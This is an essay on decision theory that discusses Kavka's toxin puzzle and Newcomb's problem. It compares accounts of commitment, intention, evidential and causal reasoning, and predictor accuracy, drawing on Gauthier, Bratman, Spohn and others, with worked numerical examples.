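The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If an intention were an order that you give yourself, you could watch the clock and give the order at midnight. Kavka thinks intentions are more like beliefs. A large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't enable you to believe it, because evidence constrains belief. Reasons for acting constrain intention in a similar way, and the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin but not a reason to drink it.

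Kavka allows that forming the intention may be very difficult rather than impossible. He also mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. They could win the money, because they would have a reason to drink the toxin.

Mele (1992) describes a stranger exception in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can control only whether he does so intentionally. Once he forms an intention, he keeps it until he has a sufficient reason to give it up. The million gives Ted a reason to intend to drink, and he will have no reason to drop the intention tomorrow, since he will swallow the toxin whatever he intends. He can therefore form the intention and collect the money, even though he has no good reason to drink.

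If Ted is possible, step 4 is too strong. Mele suggests that ordinary people fail to form the intention because they are convinced that they won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks they are convinced of this because they expect to have no motive tomorrow that could explain their drinking intentionally, whereas Ted's lasting intention gives him one.

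Both explanations leave ordinary people without the million. They also show how one kind of commitment can make another possible. Ted can intend to drink because his curse already settled that he would. Rudy-Hiller gives an everyday parallel in Myrna, an academic who kept checking her email and could not form a reliable intention to meet a deadline until she installed a program that blocked her email. But unlike the toxin drinker, who has no good reason to drink, Myrna had good reasons to meet her deadlines all along, and the blocker only removed a distraction.

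### Gauthier's case for drinking

David Gauthier thinks that a rational person can win the million, and that she will then drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once he has received help, returning it would take time and effort and bring him no benefit. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he can't sincerely promise to return the help. His neighbour knows this, so they harvest alone.

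Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly. We should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, including the promises and plans it makes possible. Someone who deliberates in a way that allows him to keep his word can make agreements that someone who reconsiders everything at the last moment cannot.

Gauthier doesn't require people to keep every commitment. An agent should keep one if, when the time comes, she expects to be better off keeping it than if she had never made it. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little, she would have been better off not promising, so she may break her promise. But if she offers $100 for something the seller would have sold her for $50, and it is worth $100 to her, she should pay, because buying it at that price leaves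 her no worse off than not buying it.

Drinking the toxin passes this test. A million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither, which is what she would have had without the commitment, so she should drink. If the donor misread her and the money never arrived, drinking would leave her worse off than if she had made no commitment, and by the same test she could pour the toxin away.

Gauthier also compares making up your mind to drink the toxin with using an explicit device. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of your intention, and you had no better method, the million would be worth a miserable night and a day of illness. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same money without the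 night on the couch.

Gauthier's opponent can agree that it would be good to make up your mind to drink the toxin and still deny that drinking it is rational. Gauthier replies that on this view a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

The couch example is weaker support than it seems. A person strapped to the couch doesn't choose to drink in the morning, as Schwarz would point out, so she needs no reason to drink then. But someone who has only made up her mind has to pick up the vial herself. The comparison shows how much she should be willing to pay for the intention, but not that she can have it without the straps, and Kavka argued that she can't.

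Gauthier's test would also favour Anna keeping a bare resolution to take one box. With a predictor that is right nine times in ten, she can expect $900,000 if she keeps it, compared with $101,000 if she had never made it and had taken both boxes. Burgess holds that she should commit on Monday but that two-boxing is rational by Friday. On Gauthier's view, her earlier commitment would determine what is rational on Friday.

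### Bratman's answer

Bratman agrees with Kavka that a rational person won't drink, but he wants to explain this without giving up on resolutions altogether. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999), he starts with why planning is useful. People have limited time and attention, so they can't reconsider everything from scratch, and they need to predict their own conduct to coordinate it with other people's.

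Bratman's answer to the puzzle has two parts. The first is what he calls the linking principle. As Rudy-Hiller describes it, someone deciding what to intend may consider the benefits of having the intention, but only if she expects that carrying it out will be rational. The second is a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide in two: she will be glad at the end of the plan if she keeps to her resolution, and she will regret it if she doesn't.

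The drinker with the one-glass policy meets this condition, but the toxin drinker doesn't. By tomorrow evening she will have her million whether she drinks the toxin or not, and if she has drunk it she will be ill for nothing. She can foresee this tonight, so by the linking principle she can't rationally form the intention to drink it.

Gauthier and Bratman disagree about which outcomes to compare:

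| | If she keeps the commitment | What we compare it with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | A million and a day of illness | Never having committed: no million, no illness | Drink |
| Bratman | A million and a day of illness | Committing and then not drinking: a million, no illness | Don't drink |

Gauthier can object that nobody can plan for one of the outcomes in Bratman's comparison, getting the money without the illness, since a person who plans not to drink the toxin doesn't intend to drink it. But she can sincerely form the intention and then reconsider at breakfast, which Kavka's contract expressly allows. She can then get the money without the illness, and Gauthier has to explain why she should ignore that option.

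Bratman's condition seems to fit more closely what most people could bring themselves to do, and it explains why refusing a second glass is different from drinking the toxin. Gauthier's argument shows that people would benefit from being disposed to keep commitments even when they could break them without penalty. Causal decision theorists can say the same about a disposition to one-box, but they don't conclude that one-boxing is rational.

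### Detecting an intention and forecasting an act

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that in both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, Anna has a reason to intend to take one box only until the predictor makes its prediction, just as a person in the toxin puzzle has a reason to intend to drink only until midnight.

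The toxin puzzle most closely resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The toxin drinker can check her bank account in the morning, so drinking in the afternoon gives her no evidence about whether the money is there, and under both EDT and CDT she should not drink. Kavka considered giving her the kind of evidence that tempts people to one-box. In his story, she hopes to learn that earlier players won the million if and only if they drank, but a private investigator finds that she is the first player or, alternatively, that past winners drank less often than past losers.

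The two cases also reward different things. Kavka's scanner detects an intention at midnight, and what happens to the intention afterwards doesn't matter. Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act, so an intention helps Anna only if it makes her likely to take one box on Friday. Suppose she sincerely intends on Wednesday to take one box but always changes her mind at the last minute. She would get the million if it were awarded for the intention, but a good predictor would leave the box empty.

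Conversely, Ted would swallow the toxin even if he had never formed an intention to. Someone who paid people correctly predicted to drink would then pay him, but Kavka's billionaire, who pays for the intention, would not. Similarly, Ben's friends can safely predict that he won't smoke, but a scan might detect no intention about smoking, because he has never needed one.

| | Toxin puzzle | Newcomb's problem with warning |
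|---|---|---|
| What brings the million | An intention at midnight | A forecast of one-boxing |
| Sincere intention, later dropped | Still brings the million | Brings it only if the predictor doesn't foresee the change |
| Act without any intention | Brings nothing | Brings the million if the predictor foresees the act |
| Ropes, deposits and penalties | The contract excludes them | They work if the predictor detects them |

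In the toxin puzzle, the prize therefore goes to anyone who forms a resolution, even one that does not last until morning. Newcomb's predictor rewards any commitment that will produce the act, whether it is a rope, a deposit, a firm resolution or a settled character. So the million is easier to get in Newcomb's problem, at least for someone with advance warning and a friend who will hold a deposit.

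A less reliable scanner would help people who can't form the intention. Wapner (2024) considers a version in which people state their intention and take a lie detector test, and puts the accuracy of current tests at 0.70 to 0.80 for both true statements and lies. At 0.75, someone who says she will drink can expect $750,000 if she is sincere and $250,000 if she is lying. The intention is therefore worth $500,000, minus the dollar equivalent of the illness if she goes on to drink. This is the same calculation as for binding, with the illness in place of the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up.

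As with Anna and Ben's year without cigarettes, what the agent does is poor evidence of whether she was committed. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin may have intended at midnight to drink it and changed her mind the next morning.

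## Newcomb's problem without warning: does the choice reveal a commitment?

Now suppose that Anna gets no warning and first hears of the game on Friday, when she is standing in front of the boxes and the predictor has already filled them. She could still give a friend a $2,000 deposit that she would lose by taking both boxes. But according to causal decision theory, the deposit would now only cost her money, because it would keep her from taking an extra $1,000 and couldn't affect what is in the opaque box.

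In Meacham's version of the problem, the predictor makes its forecast before the player is born, so nothing Anna did earlier in life could have influenced it. Suppose she read about Newcomb's problem when she was twenty and left a deposit with a friend just in case. A good enough predictor would have foreseen this, so leaving the deposit would be evidence that the million is there, but not a cause of it. Meacham concludes that a follower of CDT will take both boxes in this version even if she can bind herself whenever she likes.

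If Anna takes one box in this version and finds the million, no explicit pre-commitment of hers helped put it there, but she may still have been committed implicitly.

### Discovering a commitment

Chris Leong argued in 2018 that she was. His "formal" pre-commitments are steps such as signing a binding contract, putting up assets as security or, for a computer program, rewriting its own code. An agent is "effectively" pre-committed to an act if it must perform that act in the future, whether or not it has taken any such step. The argument goes like this:

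1. Everyone agrees that a player who can pre-commit before the forecast should do so. The dispute is about players who didn't or couldn't.
2. If determinism is true, a player is effectively pre-committed to whatever she will choose.
3. A perfect predictor needs to know only what she will do, so a formal pre-commitment is unnecessary.
4. She needn't know what she is effectively pre-committed to until she makes her decision.
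5. She can therefore take one box because it would be good to have been pre-committed to it, and be sure of discovering that she was.

Leong suggests that people insist on formal pre-commitments because they imagine the predictor as a very perceptive human. Even detectives and poker players read other people imperfectly, so in everyday life we ask for a signature or a deposit when we want certainty. For simplicity, he leaves out quantum mechanics, under which a player would be committed only to a probability for each choice.

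Someone who accepts all this still needs a reason to care what her choice would reveal, and Yudkowsky (2008) offers one in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. According to the summary in the forum's *Rerunning the Sequences* series, he holds that "rationalists should win", and that a person whose way of thinking keeps giving bad results should change it. In his version of the problem, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes down in front of a human and flies away. Its predictions have been right on all 100 observed occasions.

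Leong's argument requires Omega to be a perfect predictor, but its record doesn't show that it is. A predictor with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row. With a predictor like that, Anna could take one box, discover that she had been effectively pre-committed to taking only that box, and find it empty.

Leong's conclusion also applies to both choices. If Anna takes both boxes, she will discover that she was effectively pre-committed to taking both. His argument shows what each choice would reveal, but someone who doesn't already think they should choose on that basis can accept steps 2 to 4 and still take both boxes.

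### Is everyone committed to everything?

If determinism is true, Anna was effectively pre-committed to taking one box, having soup for lunch, and dropping her keys on the way in. Ben was effectively pre-committed to not smoking this year, and so was a heavy smoker who wavered every morning and happened to hold out until December. If every rational choice carries out an implicit pre-commitment, calling a choice pre-committed adds nothing to saying that the agent made it.

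This objection succeeds against the broadest use of the word. But saying that a one-boxer was "committed all along" could mean any of three things, not all of them trivial.

| What "committed all along" could mean | What taking one box is evidence for |
|---|---|
| The act was determined | If determinism is true, that the past fixed this act; it is no evidence that determinism is true |
| The player had a stable one-boxing disposition when the predictor made its forecast | That she had the disposition, more strongly if few people without it take one box |
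| The player had made a resolution that gives her a reason to take one box | Very little, if she had never heard of the game |

If any player's choice was determined, every player's was, so we can't use determinism to tell a committed player from an uncommitted one. Determinism matters here only because a perfect predictor would use it to predict the choice. If the predictor never errs, taking one box is conclusive evidence that the million is there, even if the player was undecided until the last second.

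A disposition to take one box is a more specific fact about a player. Some players have it and others don't, and a predictor could detect it without being able to work out the whole future of the universe. Anna's disposition helps explain why she takes one box, but it doesn't give her a reason to.

A resolution might give Anna a reason to take one box, as Gauthier argued about the toxin puzzle, but she can't have resolved to do so in a game she had never heard of. At most, she may have made a general resolution, such as always to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Few people have considered anything so abstract, and a player can take one box without such a resolution, so her choice is only weak evidence that she had made one.

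### What one choice reveals

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much a choice can reveal about a disposition. Suppose that 40% of players have a one-boxing disposition when the predictor makes its forecast, that these players take one box 95% of the time, and that the other players do so 20% of the time. Among 1,000 players, we would expect the following:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
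|---|---|---|---|
| With the disposition | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Without it | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Before Anna chooses, a stranger should think it 40% likely that she has the disposition. If she takes one box, the probability rises to

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 76%.

If she takes both, it falls to 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%.

So a choice can be good evidence of an implicit pre-commitment without being conclusive. Of the 500 one-boxers, 120 had no stable disposition to one-box. If all 500 said they had discovered they were committed all along, those 120 would be right in Leong's sense but wrong about having had that disposition.

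The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often players without the disposition take one box. If they did so 80% of the time instead of 20%, seeing Anna take one box would raise the probability that she has the disposition only from 40% to 44%. This is also why we learn so little about Ben from his year without cigarettes.

A player who already knows whether she has the disposition learns nothing about it from choosing. If she knows she has it and takes both boxes, she learns that she is one of the 20 who acted against it.

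This affects what EDT recommends. Suppose the predictor can detect the disposition perfectly but knows nothing else about the players, so it puts the million in the box for exactly the 400 who have it. For a player who knows these facts but not her own disposition, the chance of finding the million is 76% if she takes one box and 4% if she takes both. She can expect $760,000 from one box and $40,000 + $1,000 = $41,000 from both, so EDT recommends taking one. A player who knows her disposition already knows whether the million is there. Taking both boxes then brings her $1,000 more, so EDT recommends it, as CDT does.

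### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have used this effect of self-knowledge to argue that their theory doesn't really recommend one-boxing. Huttegger (2023) explains the idea in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* with the example of a player who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further information about the money.

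Few players have such a finger. But Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational player always has something as good, a "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that an earlier cause explains why the forecast matches the choice. If the player is rational, this cause can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. So once she knows them, she learns nothing more from her choice about the cause, the forecast or the money. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, argued similarly that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, which already take this information into account.

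In the example, the disposition could serve as a metatickle because the predictor knew nothing else about the players. Meacham describes a simpler case, in which the agent's earliest beliefs already include what is in the boxes. A follower of EDT who has always known that the opaque box is empty will take both boxes, even if she has always been able to bind herself, because she has never expected to get rich by taking one.

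Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get as far as Eells supposed. Let *g* be the amount by which the probability of the million is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. For the player who didn't know her disposition, *g* was 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72. Taking one box has the higher expected value under EDT if

1,000,000 × *g* > 1,000,

which means that *g* is above 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the player keeps becoming more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. As she becomes nearly certain of either act, *g* shrinks towards zero, because she is learning what she is like.

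Suppose she starts out undecided. One-boxing looks much better, so she leans towards it, and *g* shrinks as she becomes more confident. When *g* reaches 0.001, the two acts have the same expected value and she has no reason to lean further either way. If she leaned a little further towards one box, two-boxing would look better and she would lean back the other way. She therefore ends up almost sure that she will take one box, and at that point EDT arguably permits either act. CDT forbids taking one box, so the two theories still disagree. A player who is almost certain from the start that she will take both boxes ends up taking both.

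Eells answered with a model in which the player also feels an urgency to decide and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger thinks this turns EDT into a different theory, because how much a player hurries isn't part of her preferences among the outcomes. In his own model, *g* shrinks because the player keeps examining her beliefs and desires, and she doesn't stop when the two acts look equally good. She may lean towards one box at first, but once *g* falls below 0.001 she starts moving towards taking both, and she ends up certain that she will.

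It seems odd for a careful thinker to stop deliberating when her options are tied and she could still learn something relevant. Huttegger's model is therefore the more convincing account of someone who can get all the information about herself that the predictor used. He admits that some people can't. If Anna believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by reflection, *g* may stay large and EDT may still favor taking one box. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't regard herself as acting "with integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. He adds that believing this about oneself isn't obviously irrational.

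Newcomb's problem seems to involve such a predictor. If the predictor in the example also knew which players without the disposition would take one box, it would put the million in for those 120 as well. A player who knew she lacked the disposition would then still learn something about the money from her choice. The tickle defence therefore works best against predictors that know only what a thoughtful player can know about herself.

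David Lewis also objected that decision theory should advise people who are only partly rational and can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are, though he granted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind can't face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of two theories. That seems fair in an argument about theories, but it doesn't help Anna on Friday if she has only a rough idea of what she is like.

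Huttegger compares his conclusion to an older and stronger claim by Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that a present choice can't be a sign of the past for the person making it, although it can be one for other people, or for that person later. If he was right, Anna's choice could show an onlooker, and Anna herself by Saturday, that she was already committed, without giving her any reason on Friday to take one box.

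### Revealing the million is not putting it there

As Huttegger points out, causal decision theorists can accept that taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but they don't use that evidence to rank the acts. If Anna takes one box and finds the million, her choice was a good sign of what the box contained, but it didn't cause the money to be there.

This is also the causal decision theorist's answer to Yudkowsky. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer but still calls two-boxing the rational choice. Yudkowsky judges a way of thinking by how well people who think that way do, while causal decision theorists judge a single act by the difference it makes.

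The same reply applies to the last step of Leong's argument. He is right that a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor can be sure of discovering that she was effectively pre-committed. But on the causal view, wanting to make that discovery is no reason to take one box, because her choice doesn't affect whether she was already committed, just as checking her bank balance doesn't raise it.

An advocate of EDT will answer that Anna can't separate the good news from the choice. The two theories have always disagreed about this, and calling the good news a commitment doesn't settle it. To persuade a causal decision theorist, an argument would have to show that the commitment helped put the million in the box and that Anna can still influence the commitment.

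### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn tried to show this from within causal decision theory. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says that he had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but had come to think that something must be wrong with an account of rationality that leaves rational people complaining that irrationality is rewarded.

He starts by separating an act from the decision that causes it. He defines a decision as a whole state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. Ordinary models of Newcomb's problem include only the act, the forecast and the money. Once we add the decision, there is more than one way to draw the causal links.

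| Model | What influences the forecast | What causes the act | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing the agent does | The agent simply chooses it | Both boxes |
| Eells's | A hidden earlier cause | The decision, which the hidden cause influences | Both boxes |
| Spohn's | The decision itself | The decision itself | One box |

In Spohn's model, the decision comes before the forecast and influences it, perhaps because the predictor observes how consistently rational the player is. The same decision later causes her to take one box. All of this causation runs forward in time, and deciding to take one box helps cause the million to be in the box. Burgess also advised causal decision theorists to decide on one box before the predictor has gathered its information, so they have little to object to up to this point.

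Spohn has to work harder to show that the act is rational too. He does it by removing the decision from the model again:

1. In the full model, the decision is a common cause of the forecast and the act.
2. When we remove a common cause, its two effects are still correlated, so we have to connect them with an arrow.
3. The arrow would normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. But CDT treats an act as something the agent sets for herself and deletes any arrow that leads into it. The connection would disappear, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.
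4. Spohn therefore makes the arrow run from the act to the forecast. It survives, and the act of taking one box has the higher expected value.

He calls this apparent backward causation a "shadow arrow", a trace of the decision that we removed. He argues that the direction shouldn't depend on which effect came first, because the decision causes both in the same way whatever their order.

His argument keeps the simplified model in agreement with the full one, but it doesn't show that the act has any influence of its own. Spohn's comparison with smoking has the same weakness. He imagines that smoking is harmless but that the desire to smoke causes both smoking and, separately, cancer. He says that a rational person who knows this shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. But someone who has had the desire for years has already run the risk, and on Spohn's own assumptions giving up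 would do her no good. She has reason to wish she had never wanted to smoke, but that isn't a reason to refuse a cigarette now.

Spohn is more confident about the toxin puzzle, because there the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. For Spohn, being decided includes intending not to reconsider, so a person who is decided at midnight drinks the next day. In Newcomb's problem without warning, nobody asks Anna to decide until the forecast is over. Spohn answers that she may have been "committed to one-box all along", and that she discovers this by deliberating.

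He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. In its defence, he points out that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. Similarly, he says, people often discover on reflection that they had already made up their minds.

The comparison makes it plausible that Anna could have a settled disposition towards a game she has never heard of. It doesn't show that she had decided what to do, let alone decided to take one box. Spohn thinks she is committed "simply by being rational". But a convinced causal decision theorist could be just as consistent and confident of her own rationality, and a good predictor would forecast that she will take both boxes. We can say that being rational commits Anna to one box only if we already know that one-boxing is rational.

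Timing is a bigger problem. Spohn's full theory models the agent at the time of her first decision and assumes that she knows her own state of mind. If that decision influenced Wednesday's forecast, the model describes Anna on Wednesday at the latest, before she knew about the game. On Friday, she may learn by deliberating what she had decided, but she can't change what the predictor saw.

Meacham's version makes the difficulty worse. If the forecast came before Anna was born, she could not yet have made a decision that influenced it. Only an even earlier state of the world could have led to both the forecast and her choice. This is Eells's model, in which Spohn agrees that the rational choice is to take both boxes.

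*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, models the link between choice and forecast without treating it as a cause. It adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model and also arrives at one-boxing. A strict causal decision theorist can object that, on her theory, acts should be compared without this kind of knowledge.

### Coherence over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept most of Spohn's account but do not want to say that the decision is complete before the forecast. They propose that a decision is a process that begins by the time the predictor studies the player and ends when she takes one box or both. On their view, the first stage of this process is the common cause of the forecast and the act. The player may change her mind several times, and a good predictor will foresee that too.

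Viger and colleagues argue that the process is coherent because the player is rational. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit with one another and with the evidence, and a decision is rational only if it fits with them. If the predictor's success isn't luck, the player's state of mind when the predictor studied her must lead to her final choice in a way that the predictor can detect. Her state of mind therefore influences both what is in the box and what she chooses. They reject the dominance argument because it treats the choice as independent of the money.

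They compare the decision to a golf swing. A golfer follows through after the ball has gone, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. A golfer with a strained shoulder might reason that she should swing hard and stop as soon as she has hit the ball. If the shot was good, stopping will spare her shoulder, and if it was bad, following through won't improve it. But a golfer who plans to stop will swing badly from the start, so she will keep hitting poor shots.

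The comparison works well when Anna has advance warning. On Monday she can begin a course of action that includes taking one box on Friday, and if she plans to abandon it at the last moment, the predictor will probably notice. The comparison is less useful without warning, because a golfer knows she is playing golf when she starts her swing, but Anna doesn't know on Wednesday that anything has begun. If a golfer somehow found herself halfway through a swing with the ball already in the air, it would make sense for her to stop and spare her shoulder.

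Viger and colleagues also describe a player who falls ill just before the show, so a friend whom nobody has studied takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, because her choice has no connection with the forecast. Causal decision theorists give both women the same advice for the same reason, and Viger and colleagues think this shows that the theorists have overlooked something. Causal reasoning does leave out a difference in the evidence, since the friend's choice reveals nothing about what is in the box. But neither woman can change the contents, and for a causal decision theorist only that matters.

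So the dispute is about what would have happened if a player who took one box and found the million had taken both. Lewis would say she would have had $1,001,000. He keeps the past fixed and imagines a tiny miracle just before the choice that makes her choose differently. Viger and colleagues say she would have had only $1,000, because someone who was going to take both boxes would have been different beforehand, and the predictor would have noticed. They add that a last-moment miracle would make her act against her own psychological history, so her choice would be irrational.

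They also pose a dilemma for Lewis, which Terence Horgan anticipated. Either the miracle leaves the forecast unchanged and the predictor is wrong, which conflicts with its stipulated success, or the miracle changes the forecast and the box is empty. The dilemma has some force when the predictor is infallible, since then nobody can leave with $1,001,000. But their own predictor, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time, so imagining one mistake doesn't contradict the story.

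The requirement of coherence also seems to give some players the wrong advice. In the game show that opens the paper, one contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. Cassandra asks only about that and correctly predicts that the student will take both boxes. That choice fits her training and everything she believes about rational choice. If she had suddenly taken one box, she would have acted against her psychological history, like the player in Lewis's miracle. If a rational choice has to fit who the player already is, this student should take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

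Viger and colleagues might answer that her whole outlook is mistaken and that she should have been a different kind of person. But that is a criticism of who she was before the game, and she can't change that by the time she reaches the boxes.

Their account of what the choice does is more modest than their advice. They say that taking one box "reveals her nature, possibly even to herself," but doesn't put the million there or make the player the kind of person who impressed the predictor as a one-boxer. As the example with 1,000 players showed, the choice can reveal this about most one-boxers but not all, and a causal decision theorist can agree with that.

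They apply the same account to forecasts made in the remote past. The predictor foresees a chain of causes that ends in the player's choice, and only the last small part of it is in her mental life. But then her rationality can't be what links the causes, because most of them came before she existed. If Anna takes one box in Meacham's version and finds the million, she learns that the world before her birth was already on course for her choice and the prize. She may also learn something about her character, but her character had no influence on the forecast.

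## The same boxes with better and worse predictors

Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is the better choice even if the predictor does only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, its accuracy has to be above 0.5005, the same figure as for binding oneself before the forecast. The threshold depends on the prizes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) mentions some versions in which the opaque box can hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, and in those the accuracy would have to be above 0.55.

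Accuracy may also differ between the two choices. EDT then favours one box if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, as it is in Skyrms's model. A very poor predictor can meet this condition. If it fills the box for 3 in every 1,000 one-boxers and 1 in every 1,000 two-boxers, it is wrong about nearly all the one-boxers, but one-boxing has an expected value of $3,000 and two-boxing $2,000.

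Under causal decision theory, the predictor's accuracy affects how much money Anna expects to find but not what she should do. Suppose she thinks she is 70% likely to take one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her credence that the million is there should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If it is right 60% of the time, her credence should be 0.54. Under the theory, both acts are evaluated with the same credence, so the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher with either predictor. With the better predictor, one-boxing is worth $660,000 and two-boxing $661,000, and with the worse one they are worth $540,000 and $541,000.

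Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one, and notes that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. A follower of EDT has no reason to require more than 60% accuracy, which is already well above the threshold for taking one box.

### When 90% accuracy is no help

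A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 players sign binding contracts to take one box, and the predictor forecasts all of their choices correctly. It forecasts that the other 200 will take both boxes, and half of them do, so it is 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for players without contracts.

| | Forecast | Take one box | Take both boxes | Correct forecasts |
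|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 players with contracts | One box | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 200 players without | Both boxes | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The predictor is right about 900 players in 1,000. Of the 900 one-boxers, 800 find the million, and none of the two-boxers do. A follower of EDT who knew only this would expect about $889,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. But if Anna is playing, she knows whether she signed a contract. If she didn't, the opaque box is empty whatever she chooses, and under both theories she should take both boxes to get the $1,000.

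Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that high overall accuracy doesn't determine how likely a player is to get the million given each choice. Neal answers by adding two conditions to the problem. The predictor must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and once a player's choice is taken into account, nothing else she knows can affect how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right. The example breaks both conditions, and the second matters more to Anna because she knows she hasn't signed.

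Neal argues that, by the same standard, the philosophy student in Viger and colleagues' game show doesn't face Newcomb's problem. Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. If the student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that one of her boxes is empty. Neal then imagines a new student who has just left military intelligence and hasn't heard her classmates' opinions. She could treat her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students usually do, and so of the forecast, unless she thought her background made her unusual.

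*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) describes an agent called Alice and a predictor that has all of her data and perhaps more. If Alice doesn't believe the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, only two-boxing is optimal by the paper's standard.

### What a device is worth to a committed one-boxer

In the invented example, a player who was always going to take one box could still gain a million dollars by signing a contract. More generally, suppose that Anna is certain to take one box, and that the predictor recognises this with probability *r* if she does nothing and with probability *s* if she uses a device. If she uses it before the forecast, it is worth

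(*s* − *r*) × 1,000,000 dollars, less its cost.

| Read correctly without device (*r*) | Read correctly with device (*s*) | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | $390,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | $40,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | $0 |
| 1 | 1 | $0 |

If *r* is 1, the value can't be positive for a player who will take one box anyway, because *s* can't be higher than 1. A perfect predictor recognises her without a contract. But a player who would otherwise take both boxes gains $999,000 by binding herself before a perfect predictor makes its forecast, because the contract changes what she will do and the predictor foresees the change. She would gain less with any less accurate predictor.

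A contract might also not help an imperfect predictor. If the predictor can read Anna's character as easily as her signature, *s* equals *r* and the contract only costs her money. Signing could even make *s* lower than *r*, if the predictor has learned that people who sign contracts often waver and look for a way out. Ben's friends, who have never worried about his smoking, might start to worry if he signed a pledge.

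### How the predictor does it

A predictor could use base rates alone, meaning how often people of various kinds take one box. Neal describes a scheme that uses existing technology. The predictor sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It can't just ask a sample from each group what they would do, because people often act differently from how they say they would. Neal's "resourceful and unscrupulous" predictor therefore starts with fake games, and might bribe people to testify to its accuracy.

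In one of Neal's numerical examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a player's group, it is correct for 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for roughly 14% of the larger group, chosen at random, it is correct for 77% of each.

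A player who knows only that the predictor is 77% accurate can expect $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But if she also knows her group and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. The box is full about 14% of the time for the larger group and always for the smaller one, whatever she does, so she should take both boxes under either theory. A contract would help her only if this predictor treated people with contracts as a separate group.

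A predictor that reads individual character, as Ben's friends do, can recognise a settled disposition without any contract, but may do poorly with people who have no settled disposition. Other predictors might look only for contracts and deposits, like the one in the invented example. They would be easy to convince, but they would treat a player with a firm private resolution the same as one who had never thought about it.

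The most accurate method might be to simulate the player's thoughts, which Neal argues is the only way to make nearly perfect predictions. The technology to do this doesn't exist and perhaps never could. According to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, the simulated player would be conscious too. Anna then couldn't tell whether she was the real player or the simulation.

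This can change what CDT recommends. Let *c* be Anna's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she cares only about how much money the real Anna takes home. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If she is the real Anna, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. One-boxing has the higher causal expected value if

1,000,000 × *c* > 1,000 × (1 − *c*),

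so *c* needs to be only slightly above 1 in 1,001.

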